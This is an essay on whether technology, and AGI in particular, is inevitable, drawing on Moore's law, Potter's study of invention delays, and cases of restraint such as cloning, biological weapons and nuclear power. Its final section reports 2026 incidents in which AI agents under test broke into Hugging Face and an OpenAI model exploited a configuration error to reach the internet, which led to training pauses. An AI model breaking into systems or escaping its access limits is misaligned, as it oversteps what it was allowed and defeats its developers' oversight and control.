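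In 1948 Merton, who later studied multiple discovery, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Something similar may explain Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and chip makers roughly kept to that rate for about forty years. Kelly counts such steady trends as evidence that technology follows its own course. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that these trends persist partly because people believe they will. Each chip maker expected its rivals to keep to Moore's schedule, so it spent whatever it needed to keep up. Its suppliers designed equipment for chips that did not yet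 exist. From the early 1990s the American industry also published a roadmap of the problems engineers had to solve and when they had to solve them.

The strongest evidence for MacKenzie's view is the growing research effort needed to keep up the pace. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If firms had stopped believing in the schedule and held their research budgets steady, progress would presumably have slowed much earlier than it did.

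Belief alone was not enough. A shared forecast can coordinate investment when money and effort are lacking, but it can't remove a physical limit. Chip makers also expected processor speeds to keep rising, and around 2000 Intel was talking about reaching 10 gigahertz within roughly a decade. Speeds stalled at about 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot.

Moore's law has also shaped beliefs about AI, and Fisher and Severini trace many forecasters' confidence to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil granted that each individual technology eventually levels off, but argued that each successor improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how superhuman intelligence would come about, and that this was "not important". Later writers relied on surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the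 respondents in one influential set of surveys came from conferences the pollsters had run. Such surveys may largely measure how far a belief has already spread.

They also think the belief strengthens itself. A company that expects AGI soon has good reason to try to build it first, and its spending convinces others that AGI is near. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability", which attracts investors and gives governments an excuse not to act. Predictions of disaster can have the same effect, because they also present AI as immensely powerful. In Obsolete's *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, Lovely describes the inevitability of AI as a Silicon Valley mantra and notes that many people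 in technology expect either a utopia or a catastrophe.

Drago adds that Mechanize is recruiting, and that people who thought something inevitable would not need to do anything about it. The second point is weak, because someone may be sure that a gold field will be mined and still want to be the one who mines it.

All this concerns why people make the claim, which may be true even if it is convenient for them. The AI Now Institute does offer some evidence against the forecast itself. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey dates from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even if the 76 per cent were right, other methods might succeed. Fisher and Severini accept that arguing for AGI is difficult but not impossible, especially if the conclusion is only that AGI is likely.

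Predicting a technology does not always bring it about. In the 1980s the American government spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised major advances in AI. The programme had military backing and a feared rival in Japan. The AI Now Institute says everyone now regards it as a failure. That is too strong, but the programme did miss its most ambitious goals. Karpf, in *The Myth of Technological Inevitability*, recalls a magazine cover from March 1998 on which a fictional girl says she is a clone born in 1999. No one has yet shown that a cloned child exists.

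Merton's example of a bank run shows why a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to escape. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if everyone else is about to. Similarly, an AI company that stopped believing in the race would gain little by leaving it while its rivals stayed. The critics may be right that belief drives the race, but to stop the race they would have to change many minds at once or give companies some assurance about what their rivals will do.

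### Solar power

Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy, and solar power is the clearest case. Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. For decades solar electricity was far too expensive to compete with coal, and most buyers, such as satellite builders, had no other source. Governments then subsidized it despite its cost. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels several times the market rate for their electricity for twenty years. Manufacturers, especially in China, built large factories to meet the demand.

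This worked because panels get cheaper as companies make more of them. Each time the total number ever made doubled, the price fell by about a fifth, so ten doublings would cut it to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The subsidies gave solar power the kind of early lead that other technologies get by accident. Renewables supplied about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, not close to half as Drago claims, and solar supplied about 7 per cent. But new solar plants are now the cheapest source of electricity in many places, so the policy succeeded.

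A determinist can answer that the subsidies changed the order of events but not the eventual outcome. Sunlight is plentiful, silicon is common, and the electronics industry was already learning to process it, so on this account cheap solar power was coming anyway and the subsidies brought it forward by perhaps a decade or two. That is plausible, but nobody can test it, since, as Kelly admits in *Progression of the Inevitable*, conclusive proof would require running history again. A determinist who gives this answer also gives up part of the usual determinist claim, because both Kelly and Mechanize say that inventions come in roughly the same order whatever people do.

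Changing the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the date when solar power becomes cheap affects how warm the planet gets. Drago thinks the order could also change the long-run outcome for AI. As long as most people earn wages, they can pay for tools that help them compete with machines. If full automation comes first, they may no longer have the money, and companies may never develop the tools. If he is right about the market, this is a case of path dependence, but he has no example of it yet.

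Solar power is weaker evidence that people can do without a technology they dislike. The subsidies made an alternative cheap but did not stop people from burning coal, and the world burned a record amount in 2024.

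## How long inventions have waited after becoming possible

Nobody can rerun history to find out whether cheap solar power would have come without subsidies, but researchers can estimate the time between when an invention became feasible and when it first worked, and do this for a large number of inventions. If most of these gaps are only a few years, feasibility largely explains when inventions arrive, but if gaps of a century are common, something else must decide the timing.

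In 2026 Brian Potter, who had earlier counted how many inventions had more than one inventor, estimated how long major inventions had waited after becoming possible. He gave Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, a list of 190 inventions and asked how much earlier a skilled team could have built each one if given five years. Claude gave dates for 166 of them.

Each invention has two estimated dates. The "earliest plausible" date is when a team with five years to work might first have managed it, and the "straightforward" date is the later point when the job would have been fairly routine. The five years matter because they give the team time to make a missing part. The Wright brothers, for example, could not find a manufacturer to supply a light enough engine for their aeroplane, so their mechanic built one in about six weeks.

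Of these inventions, 90 per cent appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, and more than half within ten. Measured from the earliest plausible date, however, 30 of them (about 18 per cent) took more than a century. The 60 inventions made after 1900 were quicker, with 75 per cent appearing within ten years of the straightforward date. Medical inventions had the longest waits and electronic ones the shortest.

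The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses the results in *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and finds it reassuring that people invent most useful technologies quite quickly once they can. He had been interested since 2010 in the exceptions, which he calls "ideas behind their time" because people could have had them much earlier. One of his first examples was the randomised clinical trial, in which doctors decide by lot who gets a treatment. In a passage that Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes, he imagined Aristotle or one of his students recommending it.

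The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete had some of the longest delays in Potter's study. The French doctor René Laennec made the first stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some sheets of paper, and later used a wooden tube, which any ancient Greek carpenter could have made. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested that surgeons might use nitrous oxide to relieve pain, but surgeons kept operating on conscious patients until the 1840s.

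Tabarrok asks whether the late inventions have a pattern but does not offer one. Part of the answer may be the age of their components. An invention that depends on a ten-year-old component cannot have waited more than ten years. Most electronic devices depended on vacuum tubes or transistors, which were recent. A stethoscope needs nothing new, so it could be thousands of years late. The short waits in electronics therefore don't prove that electrical engineers were quicker than doctors to see what they could make.

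### The aeroplane, the turbojet and the maser

The aeroplane had to wait for a light engine. In level flight an aircraft needs an engine power of about

*P* = *Wv* / (*rη*),

where *W* is its weight, *v* its speed, *r* the ratio of lift to drag and *η* the share of the engine's power that the propellers turn into thrust. The Wrights' aircraft of 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and flew at about 13 metres a second. If *r* was 6.5 and *η* was 0.75, which are reasonable guesses, it needed about 9 kilowatts, or 12 horsepower. That is roughly what its engine gave. The engine weighed about 80 kilograms. At 50 kilograms per horsepower it would have weighed 600, more than the whole aircraft, and carrying that weight would have taken still more power.

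According to Marginal Revolution, engines with enough power for their weight appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. By that estimate, the Wrights were only about fifteen years late. The delay may have been even shorter, because Gottlieb Daimler's petrol engines of the mid-1880s still weighed more than 50 kilograms per horsepower. Steam engines were lighter for their power. In 1894 Hiram Maxim tested a steam-powered aircraft weighing more than three tonnes. It lifted hard enough to break the rail holding it down, but Maxim had no good way to steer it.

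A light engine was therefore not enough. The Wrights spent most of their time learning to control gliders and measuring the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel. They began in 1899 and flew in December 1903, just within Potter's five years. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice that autumn and winter. Someone else would probably have built an airplane without the Wrights, since Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 without having seen their machine.

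The turbojet depended on better compressors and on metals that stay strong when very hot. The engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Only the energy left over can push the aircraft. Suppose a perfect turbine would get 200 units of energy from the gas and a perfect compressor would need 100. If both are 65 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 130 units and the compressor needs 154, so the engine can't keep itself turning. At 85 per cent, the turbine delivers 170 and the compressor needs 118, which leaves 52 for the jet. Hotter gas would also give the turbine more energy, but it weakens the blades, so they had to be made of heat-resistant alloys.

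John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but for more than a century nobody could make the parts efficient enough. A modest improvement then made the engine work. This helps to explain why Whittle and von Ohain both succeeded in 1937, since they were working with the same compressors and steels. Lack of money also delayed Whittle, who had patented his design in 1930 but could not get the Air Ministry to pay for it.

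The physics behind the maser, which amplifies microwaves, was known long before anyone used it. Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that radiation could make an atom emit more radiation of the same wavelength. Normally this does not amplify anything, because more atoms or molecules are in the lower energy state, where they absorb radiation, than in the higher one, where they can emit it. To build a maser, someone had to reverse that balance. The difference can be tiny, and for the two states used in the first maser, ammonia gas at room temperature has about 996 molecules in the higher state for every 1,000 in the lower.

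*Bright Idea*, the American Institute of Physics' history of the laser, maintains that scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s. They had the theory and the optical techniques, but "nothing pushed these together". Physicists knew how atoms emit and absorb radiation, and radio engineers knew how to build an oscillator, which feeds part of an amplifier's output back into it, but few people knew both subjects well. Charles Townes did, having studied molecules in the 1930s and designed radar during the war. In 1951, while serving on a US Navy committee looking for sources of shorter waves, he thought of putting molecules in a high-energy state into a metal cavity like those used in radar. By 1954 his group at Columbia University had a working maser, which does with microwaves what a laser does with light.

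In Moscow, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov built a maser in 1955. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had described similar ideas in 1952 but did not try to build a device. If the American Institute of Physics is right about the 1930s, the principle went unused for some twenty years, and then two groups succeeded within about a year of each other. Inventors who succeed at nearly the same time may therefore still be years late, and the timing may only reflect something that recently brought them all to the same problem, in this case wartime radar and the money that followed it.

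The laser came faster once people knew what to aim for. Townes and Arthur Schawlow published the principle in 1958, and teams at half a dozen laboratories set out to build a laser. Several failed with corrosive gases or weak lamps before Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories, made one from a ruby in 1960. Potter's question assumes a team like these, which already knows what it is trying to build, and no such team existed before 1951.

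### Weaknesses in the study

Potter published the full prompt and Claude's answer for each invention, so anyone can check the reasoning. But the dates are still a language model's judgements, and hindsight could bias them in either direction. The stethoscope looks obvious to anyone who has seen one, which makes it easy to set the feasible date too early and overestimate the wait. Histories of technology usually explain an invention by whatever came just before it. A model that learned from them may treat that last step as indispensable when another route would have worked, and so underestimate the wait. Asking the model again would not remove either bias.

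The study also dates inventions by their first working examples, useful or not. By that measure, the electric lamp arrived with Davy's glowing platinum, almost as soon as it became possible.

A more serious problem is that Potter could list only inventions that somebody made. Suppose 100 devices become feasible, and people make 50 of them within ten years, make ten more later and never make the other 40. A historian would find 60 inventions and calculate that 50 of them, or 83 per cent, arrived within ten years, although only 50 per cent of the feasible devices did.

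If a share *n* of feasible devices never appears, the true share that arrives promptly is the share of listed devices that did so, multiplied by (1 − *n*). Potter's 75 per cent for inventions after 1900 would fall to 60 per cent if a fifth of feasible devices were never made, and to about 38 per cent if half were never made. Nobody knows *n*. Some of the missing devices may still appear. One that became feasible in 1950 and takes 80 years to appear will arrive in 2030, so no list drawn up in 2026 can include it. Such omissions make recent inventions in particular look prompt.

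In "Invention", a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton complains that histories cover only some of the technologies that later succeeded. He notes that 10 per cent of patents or fewer stay in force for the full term, and that only a small proportion are ever used. This is good evidence that most inventions fail, but not that feasible devices go unmade, because somebody had at least thought of everything in the patent files, and devices that nobody thought of leave no record.

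A defender of the study can answer that most of the missing devices were probably worthless. If so, people may still quickly invent the useful things they can make, though they often can't tell in advance which things will be useful. The study gives even less support to Altman's statement that technology happens because it is possible, since he made no exception for useless technologies.

### Crawford's model and the bicycle

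Many apparent delays would disappear if the wait were counted from when an invention met Crawford's two conditions, technical possibility and a market. He includes scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods in technical possibility. He used to be surprised that navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was obvious. Then he learned that a ship has to carry a telescope to read them at a distance. Counted from when ships could carry telescopes, the wait was much shorter.

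After both gates are open, someone still has to have the idea, be free to work on it, find the money and get through several failures. Crawford therefore expects a wait of years for recent inventions, decades for those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries for earlier ones. In The Roots of Progress' *Epistemic standards*, he writes that two or three decades between a scientific discovery and a product would not surprise him. Potter later found a similar delay.

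He also thinks the two sides of such a dispute need different evidence. Finding people who badly wanted an invention, tried to build it without a certain component and failed helps show that it had to wait for that component. His best example is the computer. Engineers had built calculating machines with electrical relays, but ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, was about 2,000 times faster at multiplying than one of the best of them. Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has to show that every part was available, because one missing part, however small, can defeat the claim.

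The bicycle is a good example. Crawford (2019) traced the idea of a passenger-powered vehicle to a Venetian engineer of the early 1400s, who described a carriage driven by a loop of rope. For four centuries inventors kept designing four-wheeled carriages, which were too heavy. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forestry official in Baden, built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. He covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way*, but the machine was heavy and there were few hard roads. Pedals were in use by the 1860s. A successful chain-driven model followed in 1885 and air-filled tyres in 1888, and the design soon settled.

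How late the bicycle was depends on which of these machines counts as a bicycle. The Romans could work wood and iron, so Drais's machine might have been more than 1,500 years late. A bicycle with a light chain, wire spokes and rubber tyres needed nineteenth-century materials and was late by a few decades at most. A reader then told Crawford that Drais's machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer than wood and iron. If it needed them, it was late by far less than 1,500 years. Claude had to make 166 judgements of this kind.

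At first Crawford also blamed poverty and culture. Drais, for example, was a baron whose job left him time to tinker, and few people in earlier centuries had such freedom or could have afforded his machine. Crawford has since said that materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explain the bicycle fairly well, and that he can't immediately think of any delay his model fails to explain. A reader of Roots of Progress objected that this makes the model hard to disprove, because one can always attribute a delay to social conditions. The objection is fair. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 added little more than wood and string to a tool that weavers had used for thousands of years. Under Crawford's model, one can attribute that delay to the old hostility to labour-saving machines, but Kay invented the shuttle despite the same hostility.

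Crawford suggests a way to make the model testable, which is to treat invention as a matter of chance and fit the rates to data. The simplest version gives every feasible invention the same chance *h* of appearing each year, so the share that has appeared after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

If 75 per cent of inventions appear within ten years, as in Potter's results since 1900, the yearly chance *h* is about 13 per cent and half appear within five years. The same formula does not fit his whole list. If half the inventions appeared within ten years, 97 per cent should have appeared within 50, but only 90 per cent did. Some inventions evidently had a much smaller yearly chance than others, as one would expect if a few needed an unusual combination of skills, as the maser did, or did not occur to anyone.

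### From a working example to wide use

Potter's dates stop at the first working example. Some ninety years earlier, S. Colum Gilfillan, a colleague of Ogburn's, tried to time the whole sequence for a set of important inventions. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) gives Gilfillan's averages. An invention took 176 years to go from first thought to a working machine or patent, 24 more to reach practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use. People often think of a machine long before anyone could build it, so the 176 years don't measure how long inventions waited after becoming possible. But the last three stages add up to 50 years, much longer than most of the waits Potter found after 1900.

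In an earlier study, Ogburn and Gilfillan put the average time to develop an important invention, from start to finish, at 33 years. An American patent then lasted only 17 years, and they concluded that patents alone could not reward inventors, who would need some other income in the meantime.

The best-studied case of a slow spread is electric power in factories. Edison was selling current by 1882, and according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors were driving machinery about a year later. Yet in 1899 they supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* by the economic historian David (1990). He compared electric motors with computers because economists were puzzled that computers had not yet made businesses much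 more productive. Electricity took about two more decades to reach half of factory power. Devine (1983) likewise found that steam engines still provided around 80 per cent of factory power at the turn of the century and had lost their lead by 1920.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. According to History News Network, this forced owners to stack factories on several floors around the engine and run all the belts at the same speed. An owner who only replaced the engine with a large electric motor kept the shaft, the belts and the building, and gained little. Electricity could hardly compete with an established steam engine on the cost of energy, as Wengenroth (1993) points out in *How They Won the Market*, so it had to offer an advantage that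 steam lacked.

Electricity allowed each machine to have its own small motor. The owner could then remove the shared drive shaft, arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them, and switch off any that were idle. But this usually required a new building, and few owners would pull down a factory that still made money. Workers and managers also had to learn a new way of organising production.

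The benefits were large when they came. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was more than 5 per cent, enough to raise output from the same inputs by over 60 per cent in ten years. They attribute the increase largely to the new kind of factory. Other things also changed after the First World War, so electricity may not explain all of the increase, but the timing is consistent with their account.

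Brooks thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, even though it should spread faster than a factory motor because copying it costs almost nothing. Some firms wait to see how others get on, and some don't want to change how they work. ChatGPT is an exception if wide use means the number of users, which reached an estimated 100 million about two months after its release in November 2022. But trying a chatbot takes only a few minutes. The delay in the factories came from rebuilding them, and a firm that wants AI to do much of its work may have to reorganise nearly as thoroughly.

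### Using feasibility to predict a date

An invention can't arrive before it is feasible, and Potter's results suggest that for inventions since 1900, the first working example usually follows within about a decade of that point. This is a better guide to timing than curiosity alone, and it supports the view that inventions follow once their prerequisites exist. But a quarter of these inventions took longer than ten years, and Potter's list includes only things that someone eventually made.

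AGI would probably wait less than most inventions. AI has nearly all the conditions that shorten Crawford's delay, including a huge expected market, ample research funding and researchers who read each other's results within days. If AGI needs only more chips and some engineering, it seems more likely to wait a few years after becoming feasible than to wait decades. Mechanize's founders estimated that GPT-4 waited two years. If AGI needs an idea from a field that AI researchers don't follow, it could wait longer, as the maser did.

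A forecaster also has to know when an invention becomes feasible. Potter's study doesn't show how to tell in advance, because Claude dated the feasibility of inventions that already existed. Experts often misjudge feasibility at the time. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that gas turbines were too heavy to be practical in aircraft, although a German jet had secretly flown the year before. AGI might already be feasible with today's computers, or it might require something that nobody has identified.

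Suppose, generously, that a forecaster knew AGI would become feasible in 2030, and that Potter's 75 per cent applied to it. There would then be a three in four chance of a first working example by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about as likely to come before 2035 as after. That would be precise by a historian's standards, but a student choosing a profession, or a government that needs six years to write a law and train inspectors, would have to prepare very differently for 2031 and for 2040.

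## Whether feasible technologies have been held back

Potter's list leaves out technologies that nobody made, so evidence that people sometimes decline to build what they could has to come from cases of restraint. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and would benefit someone. It is easy to confuse with a lack of interest, which is enough to explain why people don't build useless machines.

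AI Impacts, a group of researchers who study the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone had reason to expect a substantial gain from a technology but left it alone because of harm to other people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three finished studies, which cover nuclear power, artificial cooling of the climate, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers.

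The legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts technologies that were delayed or abandoned for any reason. At one count he had about 160 candidates, many of which he had yet to examine closely. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include weapons for spreading radioactive dust, which three countries gave up, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He suspects that his list is too short, because weapons that states turned down get little attention and people tend to assume afterwards that they would never have worked.

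He may be right, but some entries on the list probably don't belong. In 1963 the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better, so the United States seems to have dropped the project because it was obsolete rather than out of restraint.

The following table compares five better-known cases.

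| Technology | Feasible? | Advantage forgone | Who had to agree | Restraint so far | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Probably, since the 2010s, with many failed pregnancies | Small and slow | Scientists, doctors and dozens of governments | Since 1997 | None confirmed |
| Heritable genome editing | Yes, since about 2015 | Small at first, perhaps large over generations | Scientists, doctors and dozens of governments | Since about 2015 | He Jiankui in 2018 |
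| Biological weapons | Yes, by the 1960s | Doubtful for a state with nuclear weapons | Nearly every state | Since the early 1970s | The Soviet Union, and later Iraq |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes, since the 1950s | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in the countries that resisted it, by the estimate of AI Impacts | Regulators, courts and voters in one country | Since about 1970, and only partial | None needed, since other countries could build freely |
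| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Unknown | The few laboratories working towards them | Since December 2024 | None known |

### Cloning and genome editing

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, announced that they had cloned a sheep. They had put nuclei from an adult sheep's cells into 277 eggs without nuclei, and got one lamb, Dolly. President Clinton soon stopped federal funding for human cloning. Karpf quotes Richard Seed, a physicist who said in 1998 that he would clone people: "If I don't do it, someone else will." There is no proof that he or anyone else has done it.

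It isn't clear how long people have been able to clone humans and chosen not to. Lovely writes in The Guardian that human cloning has been possible for over a decade, while Barnett and colleagues say about a generation. Lovely's later date seems safer. In 2013 a group in Oregon made cloned human embryos healthy enough to yield stem cells. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported the birth of two cloned monkeys, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. Someone willing to accept as many failures in women could probably have produced a cloned child by now.

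Hardly anyone has a strong reason to clone a person. A clone would be a baby, genetically a much younger twin of the person cloned, and infertile couples have better options. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, although the Food and Drug Administration claims the power to stop it. The law therefore can't be the only reason human cloning has been held back. A doctor who tried it would probably lose the respect of colleagues as well as a licence.

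Editing the genes of an embryo could remove an inherited disease from a family for good. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to keep it from the children. A third edited child was born the next year, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison.

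Lovely cites He Jiankui's prison sentence as a success for restraint. It probably did deter imitators, but it came after the gene-edited babies were born, and He had needed only a small team and a modest budget. Laws against a cheap technology can keep it from becoming common without preventing its first use. That may be enough for genome editing, where the harm grows with the number of edited children, but it would not be enough for people who fear the first working AGI.

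Private investors are now funding research on embryo editing. In 2025 Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique can be made safe. Altman is reportedly among its backers. A second American company, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Since 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company would have to get the law changed or go abroad to run one. Neither company had announced a birth by the end of 2025. If either succeeds, commercial interest will have ended the restraint on embryo editing.

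### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention that bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling them opened for signature in 1972, with no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, using a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls the Soviet programme the best example he knows of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

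Von Neumann had warned that a ban would benefit whoever broke it, and the Soviet government evidently agreed. Yet the Soviet Union gained no known advantage from its secret biological weapons, and the United States didn't restart its own programme even after it suspected that they existed. Nixon's government thought it could do without biological weapons because it believed that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack.

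The Biological Weapons Convention helped make biological weapons disreputable, and most states appear to have kept to it. But the Soviet Union, which committed the worst breach, ran a secret weapons program for about twenty years that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the program's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A ban on AI that relied only on states' promises could fail in the same way, unless AI work was much harder to hide than weapons work.

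### Nuclear power

Regulators, local campaigns and investors held back American nuclear power without a treaty. Korzekwa, drawing on case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, describes how this restraint reinforced itself. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a steady fraction, as later happened with solar panels. From around 1970, stricter rules and public opposition made plants more expensive in the United States. Utilities built fewer of them and engineers tried fewer new designs, so they learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power then looked too expensive to build. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has raised the cost of building a nuclear plant in the United States tenfold.

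Regulators hold back some feasible technologies partly because of how people judge them. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will be blamed, but one who blocks a good reactor will not, even if smoke from the coal burned instead kills people. Korzekwa is impressed that regulators can hold back a technology at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

His biggest doubt about all three case studies is whether anyone was strongly tempted by the technology. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't sell. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates raised the cost of plants that took ten years to build. So regulation probably explains a large part of nuclear power's decline, but not all of it.

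The United States still has more reactors than any other country, and they supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst nuclear accident, if the owner could restart it. Borretti's claim that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere" is therefore wrong, and France and China are even clearer exceptions. But the American case is good evidence that a rich society can hold back a useful technology for fifty years, as long as it can use coal and gas instead.

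### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise one, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, proposed that nobody make one.

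The researchers thought the technology was at least a decade away, so nobody has had the chance to defect, and this isn't yet restraint in the sense defined above. It is still the best recent example of researchers turning away from a problem that many of them found technically sweet. They could do so easily because few laboratories were involved, no company was selling a product, and most of the medical uses they hoped for need only mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell.

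Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence at this early stage, but a few people can also end a field's restraint. Climate scientists long treated research on artificial cooling as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

### Mechanize's reply

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but deny that these cases are strong evidence about AI. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas, or build dams. A country that allowed cloning would wait decades or even centuries for any competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. They argue that the real test is a technology that has no substitute and brings large benefits quickly. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many states built and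 kept despite international efforts to stop them.

The five cases fit this quite well, since each technology had a substitute, a slow or uncertain payoff, or both. But the reply is also convenient, because its test was chosen after it was known which technologies people had resisted.

Drago objects that Mechanize has quietly narrowed its claim. Mechanize first held that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but later limited this to technologies with a decisive advantage. He adds that nobody can refute the narrower claim if its defenders judge a technology's advantage by whether anyone built it.

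This is a fair complaint about how the claim is used, but the claim can still be tested, because one can often estimate a technology's advantage in advance. Suppose Mechanize's founders published a list of ten technologies that nobody can yet build, stating how much each would add to a country's income or military strength within five years and whether anything else could do the same job. They would then predict that at least 90 per cent of such technologies will appear within twenty years of becoming feasible, whatever laws governments pass. Independent experts would have to decide when each became feasible. If four of the ten failed to appear in time, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, because four or more failures would happen only about 1.3 per cent of the time if the true rate were 90 per cent and the outcomes were independent.

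Nobody has made such a list. Mechanize also says that it may be possible to delay even a transformative technology, so without a deadline, any number of failures could be consistent with its prediction.

Their other historical examples are weaker than that of nuclear weapons. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machines from reaching other countries, and the American government gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases, the technology already existed and other people wanted to copy it. The examples show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, which is different from stopping anyone from building it in the first place.

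The evidence is mixed even for nuclear weapons. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them. A defender of Mechanize can reply that many of these states relied on American protection as a kind of substitute for their own weapons. That is true of Sweden's neighbours and South Korea, but much less true of South Africa.

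Both sides can claim this record because one is asking whether restraint is common and the other whether anyone goes ahead. If 30 states could each build a weapon, and each had an independent 75 per cent chance of deciding not to, most would probably abstain. But the chance that all 30 would abstain is 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600, so somebody would almost certainly build the weapon. If only three states could build it, the chance that all three would abstain rises to 42 per cent. Real decisions influence one another, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show why the number of groups able to build AGI matters so much.

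### What the AI companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Without calling for a pause, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone down together, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

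That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps, but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

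On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to give safety measures time to catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

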